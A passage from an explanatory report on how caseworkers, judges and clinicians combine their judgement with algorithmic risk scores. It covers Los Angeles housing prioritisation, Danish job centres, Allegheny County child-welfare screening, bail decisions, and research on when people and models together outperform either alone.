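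The researchers recommended giving priority to people with higher scores but advised against a cut-off below which nobody could get housing. They also stressed that the score does not show which kind of housing a person needs. The Los Angeles Coordinated Entry System is the local network that connects homeless people with housing. Its *CES Permanent Supportive Housing Prioritization and Matching Guidance* (2023), which came out before the new questionnaire was in use, required adults to have at least 8 points on the old survey or a recommendation from a case conference. The score had become mostly an entry requirement, because agencies set priorities among those who qualified mainly by how long they had been homeless or enrolled in a programme, or through case conferences.

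The guidance also required adults to have identification and proof of their social security number on file, with exceptions if the home did not require them or nobody else was ready. Even with a more accurate score, someone in great danger who had lost their papers could therefore wait behind someone safer who had them.

The region has since adopted the questionnaire as the Los Angeles Housing Assessment Tool. Los Angeles County (2025) describes plans to train providers during 2025 and then evaluate whether the scores are fairer to people of colour. *Los Angeles Housing Assessment Tool (LA HAT) Training*, a notice for sessions in April 2026, describes the tool as the replacement for the old adult survey. But the tool can only help allocate the housing that exists. According to the Los Angeles Homeless Services Authority (LAHSA), the federal housing department announced on 11 June 2026 that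 it would immediately suspend all funding to LAHSA and the regional homelessness system.

### Questioning the target in Danish job centres

Los Angeles's board helped define an outcome for a tool that the region wanted to replace. In Denmark, researchers and job consultants questioned a target the government was already using. The University of Copenhagen's *Researchers take a stand on algorithm design for job centers* describes a 2020 study by Naja Holten Møller, Irina Shklovski and Thomas Hildebrandt. The Danish Agency for Labour Market and Recruitment had rolled out an algorithm that predicted a person's risk of long-term unemployment from facts such as age, education, ethnicity and past illness.

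That target makes sense only if the aim is always to get the person into a job. Møller and her colleagues argue that for the most vulnerable people, a better goal may be to clarify quickly how long their case will take. Suppose a man is too ill to work and is waiting for the job centre to settle what support he can get. His consultant learns nothing new from a high predicted risk of unemployment. But if the consultant saw a forecast that his case was likely to stall for six months, she might book the missing medical assessment now. That forecast would be about the job centre's own process, which its staff can change.

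The job consultants also worried about how the algorithm would affect their own judgement of vulnerable people. Møller argues that the score would be redundant because consultants can often tell who is likely to be out of work for a long time. This would be easy to test by asking consultants for their own forecasts before they see the algorithm's. The study does not show that people would be better off if job centres predicted delays instead.

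The agency had introduced its model despite criticism from experts in data law, so the consultants were proposing an alternative to a decision others had already made. Møller wants the consultants to have real influence over the targets, and expects this to be difficult and slow.

Caseworkers may also want a prediction for a purpose its developers don't have in mind. Flügge, Hildebrandt and Møller (2021), in *Street-Level Algorithms and AI in Bureaucratic Decision-Making*, found that Danish caseworkers valued AI that could help them justify assigning someone to a job placement programme, both to managers and to the unemployed person. The clinical pharmacist in the Tempo study similarly wanted help in persuading insurers. A designer who asked only whether a score improved the worker's own judgement would miss this use. One risk of this use is that a caseworker may cite the score only when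 it agrees with them.

### Deliberating before anyone builds a model

The Danish consultants might have had more influence if someone had asked them before the agency committed itself. The Situate AI Guidebook, which Anna Kawakami, Amanda Coston and colleagues published in 2024, provides questions to discuss when an agency is deciding whether to go ahead with a proposed AI tool, and on what conditions. The researchers developed it with agency leaders, AI developers, frontline workers and community advocates from four public agencies and three advocacy groups in the United States.

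The questions fall into four areas: the goals and intended use of the tool, its social and legal implications, the limits of the data and the model, and how the organisation would govern it. At the invented agency, a discussion of goals might start from the fact that investigators can visit only 30 families a week. If the screeners' main complaint is that callers wait too long on the phone, a risk score is the wrong project. A lawyer might then rule out using hospital records, which would remove one of the four candidate targets before anyone built a prototype. On the limits of the data, the analyst could explain that the agency knows little about families it never visited. On governance, someone would have to say who will pay to check the model in three years.

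The guidebook and Tempo are useful at different stages. A discussion guided by the guidebook can reveal that a proposed target has no legal data source, but it can't show that 1,849 patients are too few to predict readmission. Kawakami, Coston and their colleagues studied what people needed from such discussions and designed the guidebook to meet those needs. They did not test whether agencies that use it choose better projects or abandon bad ones sooner.

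## What workers know that the model does not

Agencies let workers overrule a score partly because a worker may know a relevant fact that the model does not, like the broken leg in Paul Meehl's example. Counting overrides does not show how often this happens, because workers also overrule scores for much worse reasons.

### Private information and what resembles it

Workers have private information when they know a fact that is relevant to the outcome but missing from the model's inputs. Suppose a caller tells a screener that the children's grandmother moved in last week and now looks after them. If that makes harm less likely and no county database records it, the screener has private information. How much private information workers have depends on the model. A tool tested in Colorado left out even the current allegation, so anyone who had read the report had information the tool lacked.

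Suppose four screeners each close a report that scored 17. The county's data would show four identical overrides, but the screeners have different reasons. One knows about the grandmother. Another is tired and would have decided differently in the morning, which is noise. A third wrongly assumes that children in well-off neighbourhoods are safe, which is bias. The fourth agrees that the risk is high but thinks an investigation would do this family more harm than good, which is a difference in values.

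Noise in human decisions can come from events unrelated to the case. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) mentions a study of Louisiana judges who gave young offenders longer sentences after the state university's football team unexpectedly lost.

Agreement with a tool is just as hard to interpret, because a worker can follow a recommendation without having learned anything from it. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright studied bail judges who received an algorithm's recommendation in some cases but not in others. In borderline cases, a lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 percent. The results fit the idea that a recommendation changes how much a judge risks in making a decision, perhaps because someone else now shares the blame if it goes wrong.

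### Swapping judgements between identical cases

Alur and his colleagues devised a test that separates private information from noise. If two cases look the same to the model, an expert who treats them differently must be responding to something else. If that something has no bearing on the outcome, swapping the expert's two judgements should do no harm on average. The test has five steps:

1. Find pairs of cases with the same model inputs, or nearly the same.
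2. Count the expert's errors across all the pairs.
3. Toss a coin for each pair. If it lands heads, swap the two judgements. Then count the errors again.
4. Repeat the third step many times, say 1,000.
5. If the real judgements contain fewer errors than almost all the shuffled ones, the expert was using information that the inputs lack.

In statistical notation, the test tries to reject the hypothesis

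Y ⊥ Ŷ | X

where Y is the outcome, Ŷ is the expert's judgement and X stands for the inputs. In words, once you know the inputs, the judgement tells you nothing more about the outcome.

The researchers applied the test to emergency doctors deciding whether to admit patients with bleeding in the stomach or bowel. Doctors often use the Glasgow-Blatchford Score, which adds up points for signs such as fainting and low blood pressure. Its nine inputs don't include whether the patient takes blood thinners, which make bleeding worse. The data covered 3,617 patients at three hospitals. A patient counted as needing admission if they had an urgent procedure to stop the bleeding, died within 30 days, or went home and were readmitted within 30 days.

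Alur and colleagues formed 1,000 pairs of patients with identical values on all nine inputs, then compared the doctors' real admission decisions with 1,000 shuffled versions, in which decisions were randomly swapped within pairs. In 44 pairs, the doctors admitted only one patient and only one needed admission, so a swap would change the number of errors. The doctors had admitted the right patient in 42 of these pairs. If they had known nothing relevant beyond the nine inputs, they would have done so in about 22. None of the shuffled versions did as well as the real decisions.

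Yet the doctors were arguably less accurate than the score. They admitted 86 percent of patients, although only about 42 percent needed it, and their decisions were right 55 percent of the time. Admitting everyone with a score above 1 would have been right 60 percent of the time and still caught 98 percent of the patients who needed admission, compared with 99 percent for the doctors.

A simple model explains how an expert can know more and still do worse. Let X be what the algorithm sees and U the private information:

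outcome = X + U + luck

expert's forecast = sign(X) + sign(U) + noise

The expert notices whether each factor is good or bad but not how good or bad, and is also inconsistent. An algorithm that uses its inputs (X) precisely can beat the expert's forecast, even though that forecast reflects some information about the factors the algorithm doesn't observe (U). A person therefore needs private information to improve on the best use of the model's inputs, but having it does not guarantee that they will.

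The test suits a score with nine inputs, but with the hundreds available in Allegheny, almost no two families would match. An analyst could instead pair families with the same score, but passing would then show only that screeners had information the score didn't capture, and that information might already be in the county's files. The results also depend on the choice of outcome. If courts removed children from poor families more readily than from equally dangerous rich ones, a screener with the same prejudice would appear skilled at predicting removal.

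A further difficulty is that workers' decisions are supposed to change outcomes. Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues (2025), in *Discretion in the Loop*, adapted the test for college advisers at Georgia State University. In a randomised trial of intensive advising combined with software that flagged students at risk, five advisers held 5,269 meetings with students in the treatment group. One student had a medical condition that ruled out long walks, so the adviser put together a timetable of classes in nearby buildings.

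The researchers call an action expertly targeted if the adviser chose it because of a fact unavailable to the algorithm, and it helps the student partly because of that fact. They proved that one can never establish this from data on inputs, actions and outcomes alone. For example, if students whom advisers send to see an instructor get lower grades the next term, the advice may have been bad, or the advisers may have noticed which students were in trouble and sent them.

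Schechtman and colleagues could still check whether an action was related to the student's later results after accounting for the administrative data, which is a necessary condition for good targeting. Five of the 20 types of action met it. From this, they estimate that two in three of the advisers' actions were plausibly well targeted. The advisers' notes support this estimate, since they describe money problems, career plans and personal circumstances that were missing from the data. A hotline would need similar notes, because when a visit prevents harm, the outcome data show no harm and the visit looks like a mistake.

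### Corrections in Allegheny County

A software fault in Allegheny County showed how screeners respond to wrong scores. After the AFST's launch in 2016, some database queries returned zeros instead of the true figures, so a parent's earlier contact with child welfare might not count towards the score. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* compared the scores screeners saw for 11,802 referrals up to December 2017 with those the model would have given with correct data. Most pairs of scores were the same or close.

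When the displayed score was between 11 and 15, screeners sent almost 60 percent of families for investigation if the score was lower than it should have been, compared with about 30 percent of the others. Investigators later accepted more than half of these under-scored families for services, compared with 15 percent of the rest. Screeners also resisted some scores that were too high. They sent 66 percent of all referrals that the software labelled a mandatory screen-in for investigation, but 57 percent of those it had labelled by mistake.

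These results show that screeners did not follow the score blindly. They are weaker evidence that screeners had information that was not in the county's records, because screeners could look up the correct figures in its databases. Much of their extra information was data the tool should have had. Fixing the software would remove that advantage, but a person who reads the files would still be a useful safeguard against later faults.

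A longer version of *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, published in 2022, found that the scoring errors were not random, since a case's features partly predicted how wrong its score would be. After adjusting for the allegation, the month and the screener, it still found that families whose scores were too low were more likely to be investigated and to receive services. The results also suggest that mistaken mandatory labels led screeners to investigate some families needlessly, but there were only 41 such labels, too few for a firm conclusion.

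In *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022) asked what would have happened if the tool had made the decisions alone, with every child who scored 15 or more investigated and the other reports closed.

| Who decided | Black children screened in | White children screened in | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers before the tool, January 2015 to July 2016 | 52.5% | 41.2% | 11.3 points |
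| Workers with the tool, August 2016 to May 2018 | 61.8% | 52.8% | 9 points |
| The tool alone, August 2016 to May 2018 (hypothetical) | 71% | 51% | 20 points |

The 20-point figure uses a cut-off of 15, which produces the second-largest gap of any cut-off from 10 to 20, though workers had a smaller gap than the tool at every cut-off in that range. The calculation also uses corrected scores, which screeners often did not see. The 2022 follow-up to the study of the software fault used the displayed scores and kept the total number of investigations the same. It found a gap of 15 points for the tool (66 against 51 percent) and 9 points for workers (62 against 53 percent). Neither study had a control group, so the tool may not have contributed to the fall from 11.3 to 9 points.

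A smaller gap is not by itself evidence that screeners knew anything about the families. Following the tool's rule in half of all cases and tossing a coin in the rest would also have cut the gap from 20 points to 10. The tool alone was somewhat more accurate than the workers on the outcomes it was built to predict (51.0 against 46.5 percent). But the workers were mostly not trying to predict those outcomes, and nobody could observe what would have happened to families under a different decision.

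Observations of screeners at work provide better evidence that they knew things the model did not. In one case, a court had ordered the county to look into the family of a child who was already in custody. The family had used public mental health services more than 50 times, and the score was 20. The screener wanted to close the report because investigating would achieve nothing. In another case, the tool recommended closing a report that a mother was withholding her daughter's psychiatric medicine. The screener wanted to investigate because the allegation was serious and an earlier report had said the same thing.

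Workers can also be wrong about what a tool does. Six screeners and three supervisors told Cheng and colleagues in 2021 that the tool scored families too high if they had a lot of contact with public services, and one screener said that being on welfare raised a family's score. But the county had removed public assistance records from the model in 2018. Even before then, according to the county, receiving benefits was associated with a lower score for 45 percent of families. The screener might still have been right in effect, because families on welfare also tend to have more of the records that the model does use, but workers who correct for a flaw that no longer exists introduce a new error.

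Discretion can also widen racial gaps. Albright (2023) found that lenient bail recommendations increased the gap in lenient bail between Black and white defendants with identical risk scores, because judges varied in how far they followed the recommendations.

### Judges who do worse than the algorithm

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) tested whether judges in a large mid-Atlantic city improved bail decisions when they overrode an algorithm. The judges see a risk score and a recommendation, which they often overrule. Some do so simply because they are stricter or more lenient than the tool's designers. To set aside this difference in values, the study compared each judge's decisions with those the algorithm would make at the same release rate.

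For example, suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, and 16 of them miss court or are arrested again. If the algorithm had released the 80 defendants with the lowest risk scores, perhaps 14 would have missed court or been arrested again. The judge's misconduct rate is 20 percent and the algorithm's is 17.5 percent, so the judge's choices added 2.5 percentage points. A stricter judge who released 60 defendants would be compared with the algorithm releasing the 60 with the lowest scores.

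The researchers estimated how jailed defendants would have behaved if released by using the near-random assignment of cases to judges, as the New York studies did. Without that near-random assignment, the data would have been consistent with anywhere from 0 to 98 percent of judges doing worse than the algorithm.

In the study, 90 percent of judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10 percent did better. On average, misconduct was 2.4 percentage points higher than under the algorithm at the same release rates, an increase of about 15 percent. Nearly 70 percent of judges would have done at least as well by choosing their overrides at random.

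The better and worse judges used the recorded facts in similar ways and overruled the algorithm about equally often. To find out whether the judges were also using unrecorded information, the researchers trained a second model to imitate each group's decisions from the recorded facts. The better judges were more accurate than the model of their decisions, which suggests that they were adding something useful. But the worse judges were less accurate than the model of theirs, so whatever else they considered was making their decisions worse.

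In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to mental health, drug use and money when deciding whether to require cash bail, while the worse judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The worse judges were also more likely to jail low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which someone else had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release.

Angelova and colleagues cite similar findings from other fields. Hiring managers who often overruled a job test ended up with worse employees, and when doctors departed from guidelines for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, they usually had no measurable justification. But doctors and their close relatives follow medication guidelines less often than other patients do, possibly because they know when a guideline does not apply.

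The bail results are probably too pessimistic a guide to child protection. These judges, like New York's, may consider only the risk of misconduct, whereas screeners also consider whether a visit would help and can ask the caller questions. But the results show that private information is not enough, and that an agency cannot assume its own workers belong to the better 10 percent without measuring their overrides.

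### When a score tells workers something new

A tool can also fail because it gives workers only information they already have. The hospital clinicians interviewed for *Rethinking Human-AI Collaboration in Complex Medical Decision Making* ignored their sepsis alert largely for this reason. The model needed laboratory results and vital signs, which often did not exist when a patient arrived. Clinicians examined the patient, suspected sepsis and ordered tests and antibiotics, and the alert often followed soon afterwards. One doctor said of such alerts, "I already know that, and I've already been treating them," and put the delay at three to four hours.

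The alert was redundant, and it also added work because hospital policy required staff to respond to each one, even if only to record that treatment had begun. A nurse could silence it, but it would go off again after 15 or 30 minutes. Many alerts were false, and emergency doctors already faced more than 20 interruptions an hour.

SepsisLab, the prototype the researchers built in response, predicts sepsis four hours ahead and suggests tests, so it gives clinicians information they do not yet have, in time to use it. The unpopular early alert at another hospital suggests that staff also need to know what to do with an earlier warning.

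An agency could reverse the swap test to find out whether a score adds to what its workers already know. Suppose screeners sort 100 reports before seeing any scores and mark 40 of them "unsure". Of these 40, 20 have high scores and 20 have low ones. If 6 children in the high-scoring group later come to harm and 2 in the low-scoring group do, the score may contain information the screeners lacked, although the agency would need many more cases to be confident. If 4 children in each group come to harm, the score added nothing in the cases where the screeners most needed help. The agency would also need to know what happened to families it did not visit.

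A score can be informative without containing new facts. Allegheny's score, for example, can condense records that screeners have no time to weigh. The sepsis model did not have this advantage over a doctor at the bedside, who had only a handful of test results to consider.

### Experience, skill and case notes

Experienced workers would plausibly have more private information and use it better. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cheng and Chouldechova, 2022) looked for signs of this in Allegheny referrals from December 2016 to December 2019. It compared senior screeners, who had handled at least 300 referrals before the tool was introduced and at least 300 after, with regular screeners who started later and with temporary staff.

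Senior screeners were far more likely than less experienced ones to recommend investigation for families with the same score and similar circumstances. Less experienced screeners' decisions were closer to the scores. This could mean that senior screeners saw dangers the tool missed, or only that they were more cautious. Cheng and Chouldechova could partly test this using the software fault, and found no evidence that senior screeners were better at compensating for it. The better and worse bail judges also had similar amounts of experience, though the better ones were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

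New screeners may agree with the score more because they never learned to decide without it. Many of the screeners who coped with the software fault had learned to read the raw records before 2016. As these screeners leave, an agency could lose people who can tell when a score looks wrong. Cheng and Chouldechova urge agencies with high turnover to find ways to preserve this knowledge, though they cannot tell from their data whether any individual screener's skill declined.

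Medicine provides more direct evidence of skill loss. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish centres that had introduced software to spot growths in the bowel. Doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4 percent of examinations before the software was introduced, and in 22.4 percent of those they did without it afterwards. The study was not randomised, so changes in patients or workload may explain part of the fall. A hotline could check for the same effect by regularly asking screeners to judge some reports before they see the score.

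Models that process text could shrink the worker's advantage, because once a screener has typed that the grandmother moved in, the model can use that fact too. In *Beyond Predictive Algorithms in Child Welfare*, Moon, Saxena and colleagues (2024) tried an early version of this with notes on 277 families at an agency in the American Midwest. They used a topic model, which finds groups of words that tend to occur together, and tried to predict which children would not return to their birth parents. The best model based only on notes identified 35.7 percent of these cases, compared with 16.7 percent for the best model based on standard risk questionnaires. Random guessing at the rate such cases occurred would have identified 20 percent.

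Moon and colleagues concluded that the notes predicted outcomes poorly but contained useful context about the people in a case and the reasons for workers' decisions. This result is weak evidence about current language models, which can interpret a sentence such as "the grandmother moved out again on Tuesday". A topic model would detect little more than that the note was about relatives and housing.

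Even a model that is better at analyzing case notes can't use facts that nobody wrote down. Notes also reflect the writer's point of view, so a model that learns from them may pick up a caseworker's bias. Screeners may also write differently once they know that software scores their notes.

Agencies could measure how much of the advantage remains by repeating the swap test on pairs of reports that get the same score from a model that uses the call narrative. If swapping the screeners' judgements still increased errors, the screeners would be using information that the narrative lacked or that the model had failed to extract from it.

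## When a person and a model together beat either alone

If the swap test shows that an agency's screeners have information that a model lacks, a screener who sees the model's score may do better than either the screener or the model alone. Whether this happens depends largely on how the screener combines the score with that information.

### Augmentation and complementarity

Let L(person) be the average loss per case when a person decides unaided, and L(model) the loss when an agency applies the model's recommendations automatically. L(team) is the loss when the person decides with the tool. The loss can be a simple error rate, or it can count a needless visit as less bad than a miss. Then:

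augmentation: L(team) < L(person)

complementarity: L(team) < L(person) and L(team) < L(model)

A tool augments a person's judgement if the person makes better decisions with it than without it. Complementarity, which some researchers call synergy, also requires the person and model together to do better than the model alone. If screeners make 30 errors in 100 decisions alone and 24 with a tool, the tool has helped them. But if the model alone would have made 20, they have not achieved complementarity, because their decisions with the tool are still worse than the model's.

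*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) describes experiments in which people working with an AI did better than either alone on one task but not on another. People trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 55 percent of the time alone and 69 percent with an AI's predictions, but the AI alone was right 73 percent of the time. People classifying pictures of birds were right 81 percent of the time alone and 90 percent with the help of an AI that was also right 73 percent of the time on its own.

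### Two facts that predict harm only together

Imagine that a child comes to harm only if the family has a bad history and the current allegation is serious. Each condition is true of half the families, and the two are independent, so a quarter of the children are in danger. The model's inputs cover only the history, and the screener knows only the allegation.

| History | Allegation | Model's estimate | Screener's estimate | Average | Actual risk |
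|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | Serious | 50% | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Bad | Minor | 50% | 0% | 25% | 0% |
| Good | Serious | 0% | 50% | 25% | 0% |
| Good | Minor | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The model is always right about the half of families with a good history and right about half of the rest, so it is right 75 percent of the time overall. The screener is also right 75 percent of the time. If they combined what each of them knows, they would be right every time.

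Averaging the person's and the model's estimates does not combine the facts behind them. When harm is certain, the average is still only 50 percent. When only one of the facts is present, the average is 25 percent, so an agency with a 10 percent threshold would investigate families whose children are safe. But the averages rank the families correctly, which would be enough for an agency that could visit exactly a quarter of them.

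When the model and the screener each estimate the risk at 50 percent, the right conclusion depends on what information they used. If both relied on the family's history, the second estimate adds no information and the risk is 50 percent. If they relied on different information, a screener who understood this would treat the two estimates together as proof of danger. The screener cannot tell from the estimates alone which situation applies.

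### Why no fixed rule is safe

*A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2024) proves a general version of this problem. It assumes that each party gives a calibrated probability for a yes-or-no outcome, that false positives and false negatives are equally bad, and that a fixed rule turns the probabilities into a decision using no other information. Unless the rule essentially always follows the same party, in some situations it will be less accurate than the least accurate party alone. This applies to averaging, to majority voting and to following whoever is more confident.

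An invented example with 100 referrals shows how a person and a model together can beat either alone. For each referral, the model and the screener each give an estimate of either 90 percent or 40 percent.

| Model's estimate | Screener's estimate | Referrals | Children harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 45 | 45 |
| 90% | 40% | 5 | 0 |
| 40% | 90% | 5 | 0 |
| 40% | 40% | 45 | 20 |

Both are calibrated. Each estimates a 90 percent chance of harm for 50 children, 45 of whom come to harm, and a 40 percent chance for another 50, 20 of whom do. If each predicts harm whenever the estimate is above 50 percent, each is correct for 75 of the 100 children.

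In the ten cases where the person and the model disagree, their estimates of the chance of harm average 65 percent, and the one predicting harm is more confident. Averaging the estimates and following the more confident one therefore both predict harm in all ten cases. Both rules are wrong each time, so either is right about only 70 children. An agency that had kept records of both estimates and the outcomes could learn that the child was safe when the two disagreed, and it would then be right about 80.

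The theorem shows that good calibration can't guarantee success when judgements are combined, but it doesn't show that combining them usually fails. Peng and colleagues explain that successful methods either rely on the parties making independent errors or learn from past data how the parties' predictions relate to each other and to the outcomes. A screener and a model that draw on the same county files are unlikely to make independent errors, so an agency would need the second kind of method, which requires records of what screeners thought before they saw the score.

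The one exception is that it is always safe to follow a calibrated party that is completely certain, as in Meehl's broken leg case. Being 95 percent sure is not enough, because the model may disagree mostly in the 5 percent of cases where the person is wrong.

A worker may also be unsure how good the model is. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, ask when such a person can use a model's prediction and be guaranteed smaller errors on average than they would make alone. Despite the paper's title, this is a guarantee of augmentation, because they don't compare the result with the model alone.

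If the model's predictions have at least some known minimum relationship with the truth, and its errors do not tend to go in the same direction as the person's, the person can always gain by adjusting their own estimate a little. If the errors do tend to coincide, the basic version of their theory, which assumes normally distributed errors, requires that:

γ < δ × Var(H | θ) / Var(H)

Here θ is the truth and H is the person's estimate. δ is the smallest covariance the model's prediction might have with the truth, and γ is the largest covariance its errors might have with the person's errors. The fraction is the share of the variation in the person's estimates that is noise. If δ is 0.5 and 40 percent of the variation is noise, γ must be below 0.2. For a more reliable person, with 10 percent noise, γ must be below 0.05. More reliable workers therefore face a stricter limit on γ when they use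 a model whose quality they don't know.

Byun and Wilder compared people's forecasts with those of GPT-5, an older OpenAI language model. The correlation between the people's errors and the model's was 0.96 on a general forecasting benchmark and 0.22 for predictions of the results of social science experiments. Several prompts designed to make the model's reasoning differ from people's reduced the correlation, but only one made it negative, and only for the social science experiments. This evidence does not apply directly to a risk score, because county records contain facts that callers and screeners may not know.

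### Different strengths in different cases

A person and a model can also complement each other by being good at different cases. *Human-Algorithm Collaboration* (Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi, 2022) gives a hypothetical example in which doctors grade the severity of a disease in two equally common types of patient. The loss is the average number of grades by which an estimate is wrong.

| | Doctor alone | Model alone | Doctor with model |
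|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic A, type 1 | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.51 |
| Clinic A, type 2 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.54 |
| Clinic A, average | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| Clinic B, type 1 | 1.15 | 0.20 | 0.44 |
| Clinic B, type 2 | 0.35 | 0.80 | 0.46 |
| Clinic B, average | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.45 |

At both clinics (labelled A and B here), the doctor's judgement gets a weight of one quarter for type 1 patients and three quarters for type 2. Doctors use the model equally sensibly at both, but doctor and model together outperform either alone only at clinic B, because their strengths differ more there.

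When the model is more accurate on average, the condition for complementarity is:

(L(person) − L(model)) × E[w] < Cov(w, d)

Here w is the weight on the person's judgement, and d is the model's loss minus the person's loss for a given type of case. The left side is the increase in loss from giving weight to the less accurate party. The right side is the reduction in loss from placing that weight on the types of case where that party does better. The increase is 0.125 at both clinics, while the reduction is 0.10 at clinic A and 0.175 at clinic B.

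A team therefore cannot outperform both the person and the model if one of them is at least as good as the other on every type of case, or if the person gives the model the same weight every time. These results assume that the team's loss on each type of case lies between the person's and the model's, and depends only on those two losses.

Under the same assumptions, Donahue and colleagues proved that whenever a person and a model together beat either alone, some type of case fares worse than it would with the unaided person. At clinic B, the loss for type 2 patients rises from 0.35 to 0.46. That would be a serious problem if most of these patients belonged to a disadvantaged group.

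Pooling facts can avoid this trade-off. In the two-fact example, suppose the screener and the model both treat a 50 percent risk as too low to predict harm. Each alone then misses every child in danger, but together they could find them all without misjudging any other family. The team's loss for the children in danger is lower than the screener's or the model's, so the assumption fails and nobody has to be worse off.

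### Counting who was right when they disagreed

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, give a test that an agency could run with a simple tally. A person makes a judgement, sees the model's recommendation, and then makes a final decision. If the person never changes an answer that the model agrees with, the team achieves complementarity exactly when two things are true:

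- When the person overrules the model, the person is right more often than the model.
- When the person switches to the model's answer, the model is right more often than the person.

When a person decides with a model's advice, the final decisions differ from the model's only where the person overrules it, so whether the two together beat the model depends on those cases. They can beat the person working alone only through the cases in which the advice changes the person's decision.

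Campagner and colleagues applied their framework to seven sets of medical data and found that people and AI together did better than either alone in three. In one of the other four, radiologists assessed knee scans with a simulated AI. They switched to the AI's answer 67 times, and it was right in 46 of those cases, so switching helped. But they kept their own answer against the AI's 440 times, and the AI was right in 238 of those. The radiologists were 77 percent accurate with the AI and 76 percent accurate without it, while the AI alone was 80 percent accurate.

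In the four failures, clinicians seem to have overruled the AI too often. By the researchers' own counts, they kept their original answer in 74 percent of disagreements, and the AI was right in 57 percent of those cases. The researchers instead describe the failures as a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it.

When a person and a model do better together, the model's advice may not explain all of the gain. In a study of ulcerative colitis, clinicians' final decisions included 70 more correct answers than their first judgements. More than half of that gain, 37 answers, came from cases in which the clinician and the AI had agreed but the clinician then changed the answer. A second look at the video may explain some of these changes.

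### Designing recommendations for the person who receives them

Designers usually train a model to be as accurate as possible on its own. McLaughlin and Spiess (2024), in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, show that this may not produce the most useful recommendations. They assume that a recommendation affects the outcome only through the decision, and that it never leads someone to do the opposite of what it recommends. A recommendation to visit a family can then change the outcome only if the screener would otherwise have closed the report and is willing to follow the advice, so greater accuracy on other families doesn't improve outcomes.

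They tested the idea in an online game with 1,083 participants, who each made 25 hiring decisions. Whether an applicant was a good hire depended on both the job and the applicant's personality type. Participants knew the job, while the algorithm based its recommendations only on the personality type. A perfectly rational decision-maker who knew only the job or only the personality type would have been right 76 percent of the time.

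All the engineers were good, so participants needed no help with them. One algorithm gave the best prediction for all applicants of each personality type. Another left out the engineers and gave the best prediction for the other applicants of each type. Its advice differed from the first algorithm's for only one of the five types. The researchers also tested versions of both that gave no recommendation when the algorithm's information was less useful.

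| Recommendations | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| None | 69.5% |
| Best prediction for all applicants | 76.2% |
| Best prediction for all applicants, sometimes withheld | 78.8% |
| Best prediction for non-engineers | 81.6% |
| Best prediction for non-engineers, sometimes withheld | 80.1% |

People made better decisions with the algorithm that ignored engineers than with the standard one, even though it would have been no more accurate on its own. A rational person could have got 24 of the 25 decisions right using the last version in the table. Real participants did about as well with the simpler version as with the last one, perhaps because the last one was harder to use.

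Participants could see a chart of the whole applicant pool and the exact rule behind each recommendation, and the designers knew exactly what information participants had. A child-protection agency would have neither advantage. McLaughlin and Spiess suggest learning from the mistakes people make unaided, assuming that people are more willing to take advice where they would otherwise decide badly. That assumption may not always hold, since bail judges often did worse than an algorithm when they overruled it.

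### What experiments have found on average

In their 2024 review, Vaccaro and colleagues combined 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that reported how well people alone, an AI system alone and the two together performed. They measured differences in performance using Hedges' g, roughly the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of individual results.

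The same team's *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covers newer research on generative AI and includes almost none of the same studies. AI agents searched for the papers, read them and extracted the results.

| | 2024 review | October 2026 review |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 74 | 420 |
| Team compared with people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Team compared with the better party | −0.23 | −0.35 |

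On average, AI helped people, but a person and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. The margins of error overlap, so the second figure does not show that the problem has become worse. Only 171 of the 1,955 results in the newer review included the AI's performance alone, which is needed to compare the team with its better member. The researchers also checked only 30 papers by hand at each main stage.

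In the 2024 review, a person and a model together did worse than the better of the two alone, by an average of 0.27, when the task was to choose between set options, as a screener does. On creative tasks, such as writing or making images, they did better by an average of 0.19, although with only 34 results the true effect could have been zero. The difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant.

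Whether the person or the AI was better alone mattered more. The team beat people alone by 0.46 when people were better than the AI, but fell short of the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was better. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. Part of the difference also follows from the definition of complementarity, which requires the team to beat whichever is better alone. Any improvement on people's own performance therefore counts when people are better, but the same improvement may not be enough when the AI is better.

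This pattern does not hold everywhere. In the Dane County bail trial, the judge seemed to be better than the points system, but having the system did not measurably improve the judge's decisions.

Explanations and confidence levels made no significant difference in the 2024 review. In the newer review, explanations were associated with larger gains over people alone. Having people and AI handle different parts of a task was associated with better results on both measures. These findings compare different experiments, so other differences between the studies may explain them.

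Neither review's results apply directly to a hotline. Many of the experiments gave people and AI the same picture or text, so people had little information to add that the AI lacked. These experiments also had correct answers to score against. The 2026 review excluded simple predictive models, so its figures are weak evidence about a risk score based on administrative records.

### Whether complementarity is the right goal

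An agency that must leave decisions to a person cannot use the model alone. It mainly needs to know whether the tool provides augmentation, meaning that workers do better with it than they already do without it. Vaccaro and colleagues accept that this can be the right comparison where law, ethics or safety rules out automation.

Comparing the person and model together with the model alone can still show how much useful information workers are ignoring. But the comparison has to use an outcome that both the workers and the model are predicting, and many of Allegheny's screeners are not trying to predict whether a child will be removed from home within two years.

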